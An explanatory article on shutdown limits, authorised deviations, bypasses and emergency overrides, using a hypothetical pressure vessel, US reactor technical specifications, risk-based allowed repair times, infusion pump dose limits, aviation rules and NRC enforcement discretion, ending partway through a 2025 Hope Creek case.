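# Pre-approved limits and logged overrides in emergency shutdown decisions, from reactors and chemical plants to AI systems

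## What are deviation limits and overrides, and why do shutdown decisions need them?

An emergency shutdown is the rapid stopping of a dangerous process before it does harm. For example, neutron-absorbing rods drop into a reactor's core, valves cut off the feed to a chemical plant, or a launch director halts a countdown. Industries that can cause disasters seldom leave this decision to whoever is on duty. They write down in advance when the process must stop and set deviation limits, which are bounds on how far outside its normal range the process may run and for how long. They also specify who may override the rules and what record that person must leave. An override is a human decision to set aside what a rule or an automatic system would do. Nuclear power, aviation, chemical processing, medicine, finance and spaceflight all have some form of these rules, under various names, and AI developers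 and lawmakers have begun to write shutdown rules too.

A hypothetical steel vessel in a chemical plant holds gas at a normal pressure of 70 bar, about seventy times the pressure of the atmosphere. At 85 bar, an alarm sounds in the control room. At 95 bar, an automatic system closes the feed valve. The pressure must never go above 100 bar.

### Four numbers on a pressure gauge

The 100 bar is the vessel's safety limit, a value the pressure must not exceed because harm can follow. Safety limits for reactors have the force of law in the United States. eCFR's *Technical specifications*, a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations, defines them as limits on the important process variables that protect the physical barriers against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. The values come from engineering analysis. In an example from a training text by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission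 (NRC), the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1325 pounds per square inch (about 91 bar), so 1325 becomes the plant's limit.

The vessel will not necessarily fail at 100.1 bar. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* recommends limits conservative enough that exceeding a single one does not lead to unacceptable consequences, but it still calls for a shutdown. Past the limit, the operators are outside the conditions that have been shown to be safe. Engineers call the demonstration of safety a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe under stated conditions. The vessel's safety case would include, for example, strength tests on the steel and the calculations that connect 95 bar to 100 bar.

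The automatic shutdown at 95 bar is called a trip, and 95 is the trip point. The alarm at 85 responds to the same rising pressure, but it lowers the pressure only if a person hears it, believes it and turns the right valve. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, credits such a basic alarm with cutting risk by a factor of up to ten, provided that the operator takes the appropriate action. The trip is set five bar below the limit because stopping takes time. If the pressure is climbing by one bar a second and the valve needs three seconds to close, a trip at 95 lets the pressure peak at 98. Engineers calculate the real gap from such delays and from instrument errors. The IAEA guide shows the same sequence of levels for the temperature of the metal tubes around reactor fuel, and separately marks the point where the trip starts and the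 later point where it takes effect.

The trip mechanism can also fail. In the usual design, current flows through the trip circuit during normal operation and the shutdown begins when the current stops, so a cut wire closes the feed valve. This design is fail-closed, meaning that the activity stops if the safety mechanism fails. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine with three safety controllers, any two of which could normally carry on without the third. One failed and the turbine stopped anyway. Designers of such systems put safety ahead of continued running when the controllers can no longer vote reliably.

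The rules cover more than pressure. Suppose the vessel also has two relief valves, which vent gas if the pressure gets too high, and the plant's rules require both to work. This is an operating condition, a requirement that must hold for the system to keep running. One valve could vent the gas, but if the plant relied on only one, a single failure would leave it with none. In a 1980 letter, the NRC gave this reason for requiring every redundant component of a reactor's safety systems to be in working order. When one relief valve sticks, the plant does not always have to shut down immediately. Its rules may give the staff, say, 72 hours to repair the valve before they have to shut down. The rule-writers set this allowed time in advance.

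### Four ways around a rule

The remaining terms all describe ways of going on when a limit, a rule or a safety device stands in the way.

An authorised deviation is a departure from a limit or rule that a named person or body has approved, with stated bounds. Suppose a vessel should stay below 85 bar, but a blocked pipe downstream is pushing the pressure up and will take an afternoon to clear. The head of operations approves running at up to 90 bar for six hours, while the automatic shutdown stays active at 95 bar. The named approver, the pressure ceiling and the end time distinguish this from rule-breaking.

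A waiver is formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. Suppose a plant's rules require a yearly inspection of a vessel before start-up, but the inspector is ill. The chief engineer signs a waiver that lets the plant start with the inspection nine days overdue, and the pressure stays within its normal range throughout. Waivers and deviations overlap, and organisations distinguish between them differently.

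A bypass temporarily disables a safety function, usually for testing, repair or start-up. To check the pressure sensor, a technician has to feed it a false reading of 96 bar, which would shut the plant down if the trip were live. So the shift supervisor disconnects the trip for forty minutes and posts an operator beside the manual valve, with a second gauge to watch. The operator is a compensating measure, an extra precaution that replaces a safety function while it is bypassed. Under a companion IAEA guide on the conduct of operations, the shift supervisor likewise authorises taking systems out of service and putting them back.

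An override is a decision made on the spot. The gauge reads 95, the feed valve closes, and an operator who is sure that the sensor is faulty forces the valve open again. Trade usage is looser. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass and Override* uses "override", "bypass" and "inhibit" interchangeably for an action that stops a safety device from doing its job. The distinction is still worth keeping because nothing has triggered a shutdown during a planned bypass, whereas an override contradicts a shutdown that has already begun and may be justified.

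### The two errors

Sensors can be faulty, so a shutdown system can be wrong in two ways. It can shut down when there is no danger (a needless stop, which engineers call a spurious trip), or it can fail to shut down when there is danger (a missed stop).

Moving the trip point reduces one error but increases the other. With a trip point of 86 bar, an ordinary pressure surge when a compressor starts will stop the plant. At 99 bar, the three-second valve will let the pressure reach 102.

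The same trade-off appears in the number of sensors and how they vote. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a note by the safety consultancy Kenexis on the sensors, logic and valves that carry out a trip, compares four arrangements. It gives the chance that the sensors fail when needed and the rate at which they trip the plant unnecessarily.

| Sensors on the vessel | Chance of a missed stop when danger comes | Rate of needless stops, against a single sensor |
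|---|---|---|
| One | 3.3% | 1 |
| Two, either can trip the plant | 0.14% | 2 |
| Two, both must agree | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| Three, any two must agree | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

If either of two sensors can trip the plant, the system misses a real emergency only when both are stuck, but it stops the plant needlessly twice as often as a single sensor would. If both must agree, needless stops become rarer, but one stuck sensor is enough to block the trip. Three sensors with a two-vote rule miss fewer emergencies and cause fewer needless stops than a single sensor, so the trade-off between the two is a strong tendency that extra equipment can overcome. Even then, the three-sensor system is about three times as likely to miss an emergency as the pair in which either sensor can trip the plant, and it causes about three times as many needless stops as the pair that must agree.

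These figures are optimistic because they match the standard formulas for sensors that fail independently. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) includes a term for failures that affect every sensor at once, as when two gauges share one blocked pipe. Suppose that one failure in ten is of this kind (an invented share). By Ye's formulas, the cautious pair's chance of a missed stop then rises from 0.14% to about 0.45%, and the pair that must agree stops the plant needlessly at about a tenth of the single sensor's rate instead of 1/1,550 of it.

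Ye gives reasons to think needless stops do harm. Each one loses production, and each restart is another chance for people to make a mistake. Worse, operators who stop trusting a trip may bypass it, temporarily or permanently, and a real emergency won't set it off while it is bypassed.

### Keeping it running, and stopping it early

An override can keep a plant running or shut it down. The operator who forces the feed valve open keeps the vessel running when the rule requires a stop. Her colleague on the next shift might shut the plant down even though every rule permits it to run. The gauge shows 78 bar and no alarm has sounded, but a joint is whistling in a way he has never heard.

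Rules usually guard the decision to restart much more strictly than the decision to stop. On US offshore oil and gas facilities, the eCFR section on stopping work gives everyone the authority to halt a job that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, without fear of reprisal. This is stop authority, the right to order a shutdown without asking anyone else first. Only the one person who holds "ultimate work authority" on the facility can decide that the danger has passed and work can resume, and that decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable. Under the IAEA guide on operations, reactor staff should similarly be able to trip the reactor without fear of blame when conditions are unexpected or uncertain.

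The industry rule in BFPA's *Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024) requires workers to get authorisation before they disable or override safety equipment or depart from a procedure. The standard for reactors is stricter. Under the IAEA guide on limits, any exception to shutting down after a breach of a safety limit should already be in the plant's written rules and justified in the safety analysis, so an operator cannot invent one at the console.

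Suppose a needless stop costs the plant £50,000 in lost output and restart work, and a burst vessel would cost £100 million, counting the injuries. Stopping is then worth it whenever the chance of a burst is above 1 in 2,000. Even if 99 out of 100 trips were false alarms, obeying all 100 would cost £5 million, a twentieth of the cost of the one burst it prevented. Someone who wants to keep the vessel running after a trip therefore has to be extremely sure that it is safe, far surer than someone ordering a stop needs to be that it is dangerous.

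That calculation assumes that stopping is safe, which isn't always true. A pilot, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. Where stopping can kill people, the decision to stop needs safeguards too. According to the eCFR, the same US regulation that requires a reactor to shut down after a breach says that operators of plants that reprocess nuclear fuel must take the corrective action in the plant's own rules or shut the process down, "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety."

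### Why decide before the emergency

The vessel's pressure is rising one bar per second, so it takes ten seconds to go from the alarm to the trip point. In that time an operator could perhaps check a second gauge, but could not work out whether the steel would hold at 102 bar. The engineers had months to answer that question when they wrote the safety case. Under the IAEA guide, even a temporary change to a reactor's limits should get at least the same level of assessment and approval as a permanent one, which no control room could manage during an emergency.

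Operators also have poor information about what has happened. A procedure that begins "if a steam pipe has broken" helps only once they know that one has, and the same guide warns that staff may meet events that they have not been trained for and have no procedure to identify. It therefore describes advantages of emergency procedures that tie each action to symptoms, such as the values of key safety measurements. Operators can follow "above 95 bar, close the feed" without knowing what has failed. As a general fallback, the guide says that operators who do not understand the state of the plant should bring it to a safe state without delay.

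Whoever orders a shutdown immediately faces lost output, and possibly ridicule if the warning sign turns out to be harmless, while nobody sees the accident that the shutdown prevented. *Prevent Disastrous Decisions*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a refinery manager who rejected expert advice to replace a badly corroded pipe, then kept the unit running after staff noticed it leaking. Six employees suffered minor injuries in the incident that followed, and nearly 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment. If the company has set a limit before an emergency, the person who stops the unit is applying that limit and no longer has to defend a personal judgement to the sales department.

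Nobody can foresee everything, but a company can decide a good deal about an exception without knowing what will cause it: whose approval it needs, how long it may last, and what the person who makes it must write down. The IAEA guide accepts that a safety analysis covers only a finite number of events. Jan Hayes, who studied the decisions of senior operations staff, found that they follow the rules but also draw on long experience to set their own "line in the sand" for situations that rule-writers may not have foreseen. That line is also a limit that people settle on before things get worse.

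### From limit to record and back

These pieces form a cycle: set the limit, stop or deviate, record, review, and revise the limit. For the vessel, engineers first set the limit at 95 bar and write down why. Under the IAEA guide, every limit should have a written justification and be worded so that there is no doubt whether it has been breached. Suppose that one January night the pressure either reaches 95 and the plant trips, or rises to 88 and the head of operations approves a six-hour deviation. In both cases, someone records the readings, times, names and reasons. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, US law requires the operator to notify the regulator, review the event, and record its cause and the corrective action. The operator may not restart the reactor until the regulator gives permission.

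Suppose the vessel's review finds four trips in a month, all within a second of the compressor starting. The engineers could change the way the compressor starts, add a third sensor, or raise the trip point to 96 bar. Raising the trip point is the cheapest option but needs the most care, because it reduces a margin that the original analysis included on purpose. The new trip point needs the same analysis as the original. The review should also cover deviations that ended well. Six quiet hours at 90 bar are weak evidence that the vessel can safely run there every day, though a manager with orders to fill may think otherwise. Limits also go out of date as equipment ages, even without an incident, and the IAEA guide says operators should review them periodically even at unmodified plants.

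## How is a shutdown limit set, and how is running outside it approved in advance?

The example vessel's 95 bar trip and 100 bar safety limit are invented. A US nuclear plant bases its actual limits on a safety analysis report, in which the plant's owner analyses the faults and accidents the reactor must withstand. The owner derives the plant's binding operating rules, called technical specifications, from that report, and they become part of the operating licence.

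10 CFR 50.36, the regulation that governs a reactor's technical specifications, also requires the owner to submit a summary of the reasons for them, but this summary is not part of the binding specifications. The *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, an NRC training text on boiling water reactors, explains that a plant can revise its written reasons without a licence amendment, provided the change raises no safety question that the NRC has yet to review. It cannot revise the limits that way. Trainees learn to read the reasons before they decide whether the plant meets a specification, because the reasons often include details of what counts as working equipment.

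### One pressure, four kinds of rule

The regulation sorts the most important rules into layers. In a boiling water reactor, where water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel, all the layers apply to the steam pressure.

| Layer in 10 CFR 50.36 | For reactor pressure | If the plant does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | 1325 pounds per square inch (psi), about 91 bar | Shut down; no restart until the NRC authorises it |
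| Limiting safety system setting | The pressures at which the reactor trips and the relief valves open | Take appropriate action, which may include shutting down |
| Limiting condition for operation | No more than 1020 psi, about 70 bar, at the top of the vessel | Restore the pressure within 15 minutes, or be in hot shutdown within 12 hours |
| Surveillance requirement | Check the pressure every 12 hours | A missed check can count against the equipment, with limited grace |

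The second layer is the trip point, which has a different name in law, and the third is the operating condition, such as the rule that both of the vessel's relief valves must work. The figure of 1020 comes from the NRC's model specification, which puts it in brackets because each plant fills in its own.

The 1020 operating limit keeps the plant within the assumptions used to analyze accidents. Engineers who calculate how high the pressure will climb in an accident have to assume a starting pressure, and they deliberately choose one beyond the normal range. If the plant ran above that figure, the calculation would no longer describe it, and nobody could be sure that the trip would act soon enough. The limit is therefore needed even though it is about 300 psi below the safety limit, with the trip and the relief valves in between.

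Most operating conditions concern equipment, and the regulation sets four tests for deciding which items need a condition. The first covers instruments that detect a serious weakening of the reactor's pressure boundary. The second covers the starting assumptions of the accident analysis, such as the 1020 psi starting pressure. The third covers equipment that the analysis relies on to limit an accident, such as a pump, and the condition requires that equipment to work. The fourth covers anything that operating experience or a risk calculation has shown to be significant for public safety, whether or not the original analysis relied on it. The NRC manual's example is the instrumentation that cuts the reactor's power by stopping the coolant circulation pumps if the control rods fail to go in.

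Surveillance requirements keep the other layers valid over time. For example, engineers set a trip point by assuming how many seconds the control rods take to enter the core. Rods slow down with wear and age, so staff time them periodically. A rod that still works but has slowed may be enough to invalidate a trip point that was correct when the plant opened.

### Working backwards to a trip point

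The regulation contains no formula for a trip point. It requires a setting at which automatic action will correct the problem before the plant exceeds the safety limit. To find one, engineers start at the limit and subtract everything that could go wrong between the gauge and the valve. For the example vessel:

- The safety limit is 100 bar.
- The gauge may read up to 2 bar too low, which leaves 98.
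- The pressure may rise another 3 bar before the feed valve has closed, which leaves 95.

In the worst case, the gauge shows 95 bar when the trip starts, but the true pressure is already 97. Three seconds later the valve is shut and the pressure peaks at 100, exactly on the limit. With a trip at 96, the same fault would end at 101. A careful engineer would probably set the trip another bar lower to allow for anything the calculation has missed, though this would cause more needless stops.

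The 2 bar subtracted for the gauge combines several smaller errors. For example, the calibration could be out by 1.2 bar, the reading could drift by another 1.2 bar between tests, and heat in the room could shift it by 1.0 bar. These add up to 3.4 bar, but all three are unlikely to be at their worst in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, engineers often combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 1.97 bar, or roughly 2. If one hot pipe causes both the drift and the heat error, they are not independent, and this method understates the total. The simple sum would then be safer, and it would put the trip at 93.6 bar.

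The 3 bar is the rate of pressure rise, 1 bar a second, multiplied by the 3-second delay. The rate has to be the fastest that any credible fault could cause, so the trip point may be too high if the list of faults is incomplete. If somebody later finds a fault that raises the pressure at 2 bar a second, the rise during the delay becomes 6 bar and the trip point has to come down to 92 bar.

Staff use the same sum to decide how to respond to a bad test result. Suppose a technician finds the gauge reading 2.5 bar low. Even if the pressure has never been above 80 bar, the worst case is now 95 plus 2.5 plus 3, or 100.5 bar. The trip no longer does its job, so staff have to treat it as broken. For a reactor, the regulation requires the plant to act when it finds that an automatic safety system does not work as required, then to report the matter, review it and record the cause.

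Reactor engineers also use this method for quantities less familiar than pressure. If a bundle of fuel rods gets too hot, steam can blanket the metal and the fuel may fail. To track how close a bundle is to that point, engineers divide the power at which steam blanketing could start by the power the bundle is producing. A ratio of 1.40, the operating limit in one of the NRC manual's exercises, means the bundle is running at about 71% of the power at which blanketing could start. The safety limit is a lower ratio, and the gap between the two limits allows for the drop engineers calculate for a sudden pressure surge.

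Very little of this depends on quick human action. In the safety analysis for a major loss of coolant, the operators' first required action is to start cooling the large pool of water that condenses the escaping steam, and they have ten minutes to do it.

### How long may a plant run with something broken?

Shutting down the reactor every time equipment breaks would be costly and, as the arithmetic below suggests, sometimes less safe than a quick repair. The regulation therefore requires a plant that does not meet an operating condition to either shut down or follow a remedy that its technical specifications already permit. The remedy is usually to repair the fault within an allowed time.

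The model specification for reactor pressure is among the shortest. Its first line gives staff 15 minutes to "Restore reactor steam dome pressure to within limit". If they miss that deadline, the second line gives them 12 hours to reach hot shutdown, in which the nuclear reaction has stopped but the water is still hot. The NRC approved the 15 minutes when it approved the specification, so the shift needs no further approval to use them and only has to track the time.

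Allowed times for equipment are longer. NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter to every reactor owner, describes an allowed time as "a temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion". That criterion requires a safety system to still do its job after any one part fails, which is why the example vessel needs two relief valves.

In a case based on the letter's examples, a plant has two emergency diesel generators, which power the safety pumps if the electricity grid fails. At 8 a.m. on Monday, staff find that one will not start. The specification gives them 72 hours, until 8 a.m. on Thursday, provided the pumps and valves on the other generator's side all work. At noon on Tuesday, one of those pumps fails. Its twin depends on the failed generator, so the plant would have neither pump if the grid went down. The 72 hours no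 longer apply. Unless they fix one of the faults first, the staff must stop the nuclear reaction by 1 p.m., reach hot shutdown by 7 p.m., and have the reactor cold by 1 a.m. on Thursday, seven hours before the original allowance would have run out.

That sequence of one hour, then six, then thirty is also the general fallback for pressurised water reactors. The NRC wrote individual rules for single failures, with few exceptions. There are too many combinations of failures to write a rule for each, so a general rule covers whatever the individual ones leave out. For example, if both containment sprays, which cool the building around the reactor, are out of action and the specification only mentions one, the fallback applies and the shutdown starts within an hour.

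In general, the less protection remains, the less time the plant gets for repairs. The letter's model allows 72 hours with one generator out, but only 24 if the plant loses both its connections to the grid. Some specifications allow no repair time. At Nine Mile Point, a plant in New York State, an older rule required all six pressure relief valves in a set to work. If any did not, the operators had ten hours to bring the pressure down to 110 psi.

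The letter also asked owners to make sure staff check the plant's logs promptly when they find a fault, and again before taking any equipment out of service. Otherwise a maintenance crew could dismantle the second pump for its yearly overhaul on the day the first one failed.

Tests sometimes require a plant to operate outside its normal limits, and the specifications also include exceptions for these, based on analysis done in advance. To measure how firmly the control rods hold the reactor shut down, staff have to withdraw several rods during refuelling, when interlocks normally allow only one. A special section of the specifications lifts the ordinary requirement for this test if staff meet a list of substitute conditions. Another entry allows tests without the usual pumped circulation, because the safety analysis shows that natural circulation removes enough heat at up to half power.

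### The arithmetic of an allowed time

The early allowed times rested largely on engineering judgement. Since the mid-1980s the NRC has also accepted arguments that use probabilistic risk assessment, a model that adds up the chances of all the known ways in which a plant could reach an accident. For reactors the accident is usually core damage. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.177, in its 2011 revision, gives the formula for a single outage:

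added risk = (accident frequency with the equipment out − normal accident frequency) × time out

Suppose the normal frequency of core damage is 1 in 100,000 a year, and with one pump out of service it rises to 5 in 100,000, an increase of 4 in 100,000 a year. If the limit on added risk is one in a million per outage, the allowed time is one millionth divided by 4 in 100,000, which is 0.025 years, or about nine days.

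The budget of one in a million is an assumption in this example, although US licence applications commonly treat an added risk of about that size as small. The guide recommends customary periods, such as 72 hours, 7 days or 14 days, rather than an unusual one like nine days, because they simplify scheduling and auditing. Seven days would add a risk of about 0.8 in a million and fourteen would add about 1.5 in a million, so the plant would ask for seven.

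If a second item is out of service at the same time, the risk budget can run out much sooner. For example, if the two failures together raise the frequency to 50 in 100,000, the same budget lasts about 18 hours. The NRC therefore asks plants to consider combinations of outages. Plants must identify and restrict the dangerous combinations in advance, and have a standing programme to catch any that nobody listed.

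The formula covers one outage, but a pump may break more than once. Three seven-day outages in a year would add about 2.3 in a million to the probability of an accident, even though each stayed within its risk limit. So the guide also calls for calculating the change in yearly accident frequency. It calls for the same two calculations for large early releases of radioactivity.

Shutting down has its own risk, because it changes the state of the whole plant and gives people and equipment new chances to fail. Suppose each shutdown carries a 0.4 in a million chance of core damage (an invented figure). Running with the broken pump adds about 0.11 in a million a day, so a shutdown is as dangerous as about three and a half days of continued running. If the repair needs only two more days, it is safer to keep running until it is finished. The NRC suggests that owners who want a longer repair time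 may find this comparison useful when their calculated risk is near or somewhat above the guideline.

### Why the number is not enough

The guide tells owners not to submit requests that rest on risk calculations alone, mainly because a risk model includes only the failures its builders thought of. A plant with several independent ways to cool its core has some protection against failures nobody foresaw, but the model's risk estimate doesn't reflect that protection. An owner who asks for a longer allowed time must also show that the plant keeps its layers of protection and that no single new weakness, such as the same untested spare part in both pumps, could defeat them together.

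The owner must also check that the plant would still meet the criteria in its original safety analysis with the equipment out and nothing else broken. If it would not, the plant has lost a safety function, and a low probability of an accident does not make up for that loss. The NRC does not want an owner to justify a longer repair time mainly by promising extra precautions, such as additional patrols. It also asks whether the plant would schedule the work when bad weather is forecast, since that is when the grid is most likely to fail.

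The NRC replaced the 2011 text with Revision 2, the current version, in January 2021. Revision 2 still covers allowed times and the intervals between tests, according to NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021).

Some plants can calculate an allowed repair time for their current situation, under a programme that the NRC has approved beforehand. The specification keeps its fixed time, say eight days, but staff may use a longer one if the plant's risk model supports it. They must recalculate whenever the state of the plant changes, and within 12 hours if the change is an unexpected failure. No calculated time may exceed 30 days. For example, if losing a minor component raises the accident frequency by only two in a million a year, the one-in-a-million budget would let it stay broken for six months, but the cap cuts that to 30 days. The cap makes sense if one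 trusts the model less for longer times, and it also stops a temporary repair period from becoming the normal way of running.

The US NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would give calculated risk more weight in a related rule on which changes a plant owner may make without asking the NRC first. Owners could use risk figures to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk, which is one of the rule's tests.

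### Limits with no planned exception

For a safety limit, the regulation has no second choice of following an approved remedy. There is no allowed time for running outside the limit, and nobody can apply for one in advance.

The two limits are treated differently because engineers have studied the plant with one generator out and can say what protection remains and roughly how much risk each extra day adds. They have no such analysis for operation above the safety limit, so they have nothing to put into the formula. The safety limit is also the last limit. If an operating condition fails, the trip can still shut the plant down before harm occurs, but above 1325 psi the trip and the relief valves have already failed to hold the pressure, and the plant is relying on whatever reserve strength the steel has.

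The NRC applies similar reasoning to a complete loss of a safety function. Plant staff may not use a calculated allowed time if they have deliberately taken every copy of a required system out of service. If the last copy breaks unexpectedly, they may use a calculated time only if at least one copy still gets some credit in the risk model. The rule is stricter for planned outages because the owner could have chosen another week. A separate provision covers operators who have to break a specification in an emergency to protect the public.

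The newer US rules for commercial reactors, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*, are meant to fit any technology. They keep the choice between shutdown and approved remedy almost word for word. Owners must also identify who in the organisation has the authority to change the plant's configuration and make sure that every affected department approves the change.

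### Hard and soft limits

Hospitals face the same question on a smaller scale with infusion pumps, which push a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse types in. A typing error can turn 10 into 100, so modern pumps contain a library of drugs with limits that the hospital has chosen. A soft limit triggers a warning, which the nurse can override by confirming the dose. A hard limit prevents the pump from starting until the nurse enters a lower dose.

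An infusion pump might have a soft limit of 12 milligrams an hour and a hard limit of 25 for a painkiller that most patients receive at 2 to 10. A cancer patient who has taken the drug for months may need 15, so the nurse reads the warning, checks the prescription and confirms the dose. If another nurse means to enter 10.0 but leaves out the decimal point and types 100, the pump will not run.

The choice between a hard and a soft limit depends on how many correct doses exceed it. Suppose that in 10,000 infusions, 200 patients need between 12 and 25 milligrams, and nurses enter a dose in that range by mistake 10 times. A hard limit at 12 would stop the 10 mistakes but also deny 200 people in pain the right dose. A soft limit would let nurses give those patients the right dose, but 200 of its 210 warnings would be false alarms, and nurses who see mostly false alarms tend to press "confirm"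 without reading. Suppose also that nurses enter a dose above 25 by mistake five times and no patient needs that much. A hard limit at 25 would then stop all five mistakes without blocking a correct dose. If a patient did need more than 25, the hospital would need another way to give the dose, involving a pharmacist or a senior doctor.

A hard limit means something different for a drug pump than for a reactor. The pump's software blocks a dose over the limit, unless a nurse selects the general mode that many pumps have, which has no drug limits. A reactor's pressure can pass 1325 psi, but that limit is still hard because the law then removes the owner's choice.

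An operating condition resembles a soft limit on an infusion pump, since the plant may go past it and keep running. But a nurse can override a soft limit herself in a few seconds at the bedside, while the reactor's staff use a permission that the regulator granted long before. The reactor's permission also expires, whereas a dose that a nurse confirms will usually run at that rate until somebody changes it.

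## Who may break a limit in an emergency?

Allowed times and approved remedies help only with failures that somebody foresaw. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. Its crew needed to shut off the accumulators, tanks of water under pressurised nitrogen that empty into the reactor when its pressure falls, while the pressure was still substantial, to keep the nitrogen out of the core. The plant's technical specifications prohibited this, and nobody had foreseen the need for it when the plant got its licence.

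NRC regulations at the time allowed no departure from a licence under any circumstances. In 1982 the Commission's secretary circulated a proposed rule to change that (Chilk, 1982, *Staff Requirements*). The reasons were that owners were understandably reluctant to break their licences, and that strict compliance could keep them from protecting the public. Several failures at once could make emergency procedures conflict, and a routine test might fall due during an accident and take up the crew's attention or a pump they needed. The final rule came out on 1 April 1983 and is now 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y).

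### The conditions for breaking a reactor's rules

The rule lets a plant's owner take reasonable action that departs from the licence or the technical specifications, but only in an emergency, which it doesn't define. The Commission admitted in 1982 that its proposal gave little guidance on recognising an emergency, and no standards for deciding afterwards whether to punish an owner who had misjudged one. It asked for public comment on both.

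The action must also be "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety". An action taken only to save an expensive turbine does not qualify. A response to a danger that will take a week to develop does not qualify either, because the owner could ask for a licence amendment in that time, and the Commission did not intend the rule for cases where an amendment is possible.

Finally, there must be no immediately apparent lawful action that would give "adequate or equivalent protection". "Apparent" covers only options the crew could see at the time, not one an engineer works out a month later. On a plain reading, "adequate" means that if a lawful action would protect the public well enough, the crew has to take it, even if breaking the rules would work slightly better.

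Suppose a pipe breaks and the core will be uncovered in 40 minutes. One pump is available, but the specifications bar its use until it has passed a two-hour test. The crew may start it untested. If a second, tested pump is ready, they may not, because they can use that one without breaking the specifications.

### Who has to approve

At least a licensed senior operator must approve the action before anyone takes it. Senior operators supervise the operators at the controls and hold a higher licence. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky argued for this requirement in 1982, saying that ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the technical specifications. An operator who doesn't know why a limit exists is poorly placed to judge when breaking it is safe.

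A group that reviewed the Three Mile Island accident had wanted to require the agreement of the most senior people available from both the company and the NRC. The Commission refused to require its own staff's agreement because that would have amended the licence without the usual procedure and shifted responsibility for safety from the owner to the regulator. The NRC employee on site might also not have been qualified to judge. The owner must notify the NRC, beforehand if time permits, and the NRC reviews the decision afterwards. The NRC said in 1982 that it would penalise an owner only if the action was unreasonable in the circumstances.

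The senior operator's approval is only the minimum requirement. According to NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a proposed guidance note, the decision passes to more senior company staff if they are available. They need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. This fits poorly with Gilinsky's argument, because a plant manager may know less about the limits than the senior operator and is probably more directly responsible for the plant's earnings. But the manager may also have a team of engineers to consult. Some companies require both people to agree, which the NRC permits but does not demand.

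The newer US reactor rules, known as Part 53, repeat the conditions almost word for word in section 53.740(h) (*Facility licensee requirements*), but they let more people approve a departure. At plants whose design does not depend on operators to limit an accident, a "generally licensed reactor operator" can approve one. These operators are licensed under a general rule and do not apply to the NRC individually. The change is easier to defend at such plants because a wrong decision in the control room should matter less, though an operator could still make things worse by switching off something that was working. A separate section of the Code of Federal Regulations allows departures in a national security emergency, which must be established by an act of Congress or a government order.

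### A pilot decides alone

The equivalent US rule for aircraft, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general flight rules to the extent needed to meet the emergency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ask for a written report afterwards.

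A pilot with smoke in the cabin can therefore dive through an assigned altitude without clearance and fly faster than the normal speed limit near the ground. The pilot doesn't need approval and doesn't have to establish first that no lawful option would work. But the rule allows deviations only to the extent the emergency requires. If the smoke clears and the aircraft is flying normally, the pilot can't break the speed limit to make up lost time.

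The difference makes sense given each crew's options. A reactor crew in doubt can usually shut the reactor down, and there are normally other qualified people in the building. A pilot can't stop in midair, may have only the co-pilot to ask, and is personally at risk if the decision is wrong.

### Asking the regulator to look away

Many difficult cases are not emergencies, so the emergency rule does not cover them. For example, a reactor may be running steadily with one broken part that needs only another day to repair, but the time allowed for the repair is about to expire. The NRC has a third option for such cases, the Notice of Enforcement Discretion (NOED), in which it agrees not to enforce a particular requirement for a stated time.

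The NRC's staff procedure, *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), starts from the view that a reactor is safest either at steady power or fully shut down, and that moving between the two can add risk. An owner may ask for a notice when there is no time to amend the licence and complying with it would force a potentially unnecessary shutdown, delay startup needlessly, or require a test unsuited to the plant's condition. An owner may also ask for one when a shutdown during severe weather would weaken an already strained grid. The owner may not use a notice to get through planned maintenance, to run beyond a safety limit, to excuse a violation that has already happened, or for "operational expediency".

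The owner has to provide:

- the reasons why it could not reasonably have avoided the problem and why a licence amendment won't do;
- the requirement it will violate, and when the allowed time runs out;
- the cause of the fault, and whether similar equipment could have it too;
- an evaluation of the dangers, including the weather forecast and the state of the grid;
- a repair timetable that is very likely to hold;
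- the compensating measures, such as stopping other maintenance;
- evidence that the added risk is minimal;
- confirmation that its own safety reviewers have approved the request.

Under the risk guideline, the added chance of core damage over the whole period should be no more than 5 in 10 million, and the added chance of a large early release of radioactivity no more than 5 in 100 million. The core damage figure is half the one-in-a-million budget in the earlier example of an allowed time. The NRC does not treat either figure as pass or fail, and it accepts a reasoned argument in place of a calculation.

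The head of the NRC's regional office decides whether to issue a notice, with the agreement of the reactor office at headquarters, and NRC analysts make their own estimate of the risk. The NRC does not have to issue one, and until it does, the owner must keep following the specifications, even if that means starting to shut down. Notices lasting more than five days should be rare, although the same document elsewhere calls for extra justification after 72 hours. The NRC can end a notice early for any reason. Operating under a notice still violates the licence, and the NRC will normally take action over any earlier violation that helped cause the problem.

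### Hope Creek, January 2025

Hope Creek, a reactor in New Jersey, has four emergency diesel generators, called A to D. On 27 January 2025 staff took A out of service for planned maintenance. The specifications allowed 14 days for this because the plant had an extra source of backup power. At 7:35 a.m. on 31 January staff declared D out of action too, because of a problem in its oil system. With two generators out, the plant had two hours to restore one. If it could not, it had another twelve hours to reach hot shutdown, which made the deadline 9:35 p.m.

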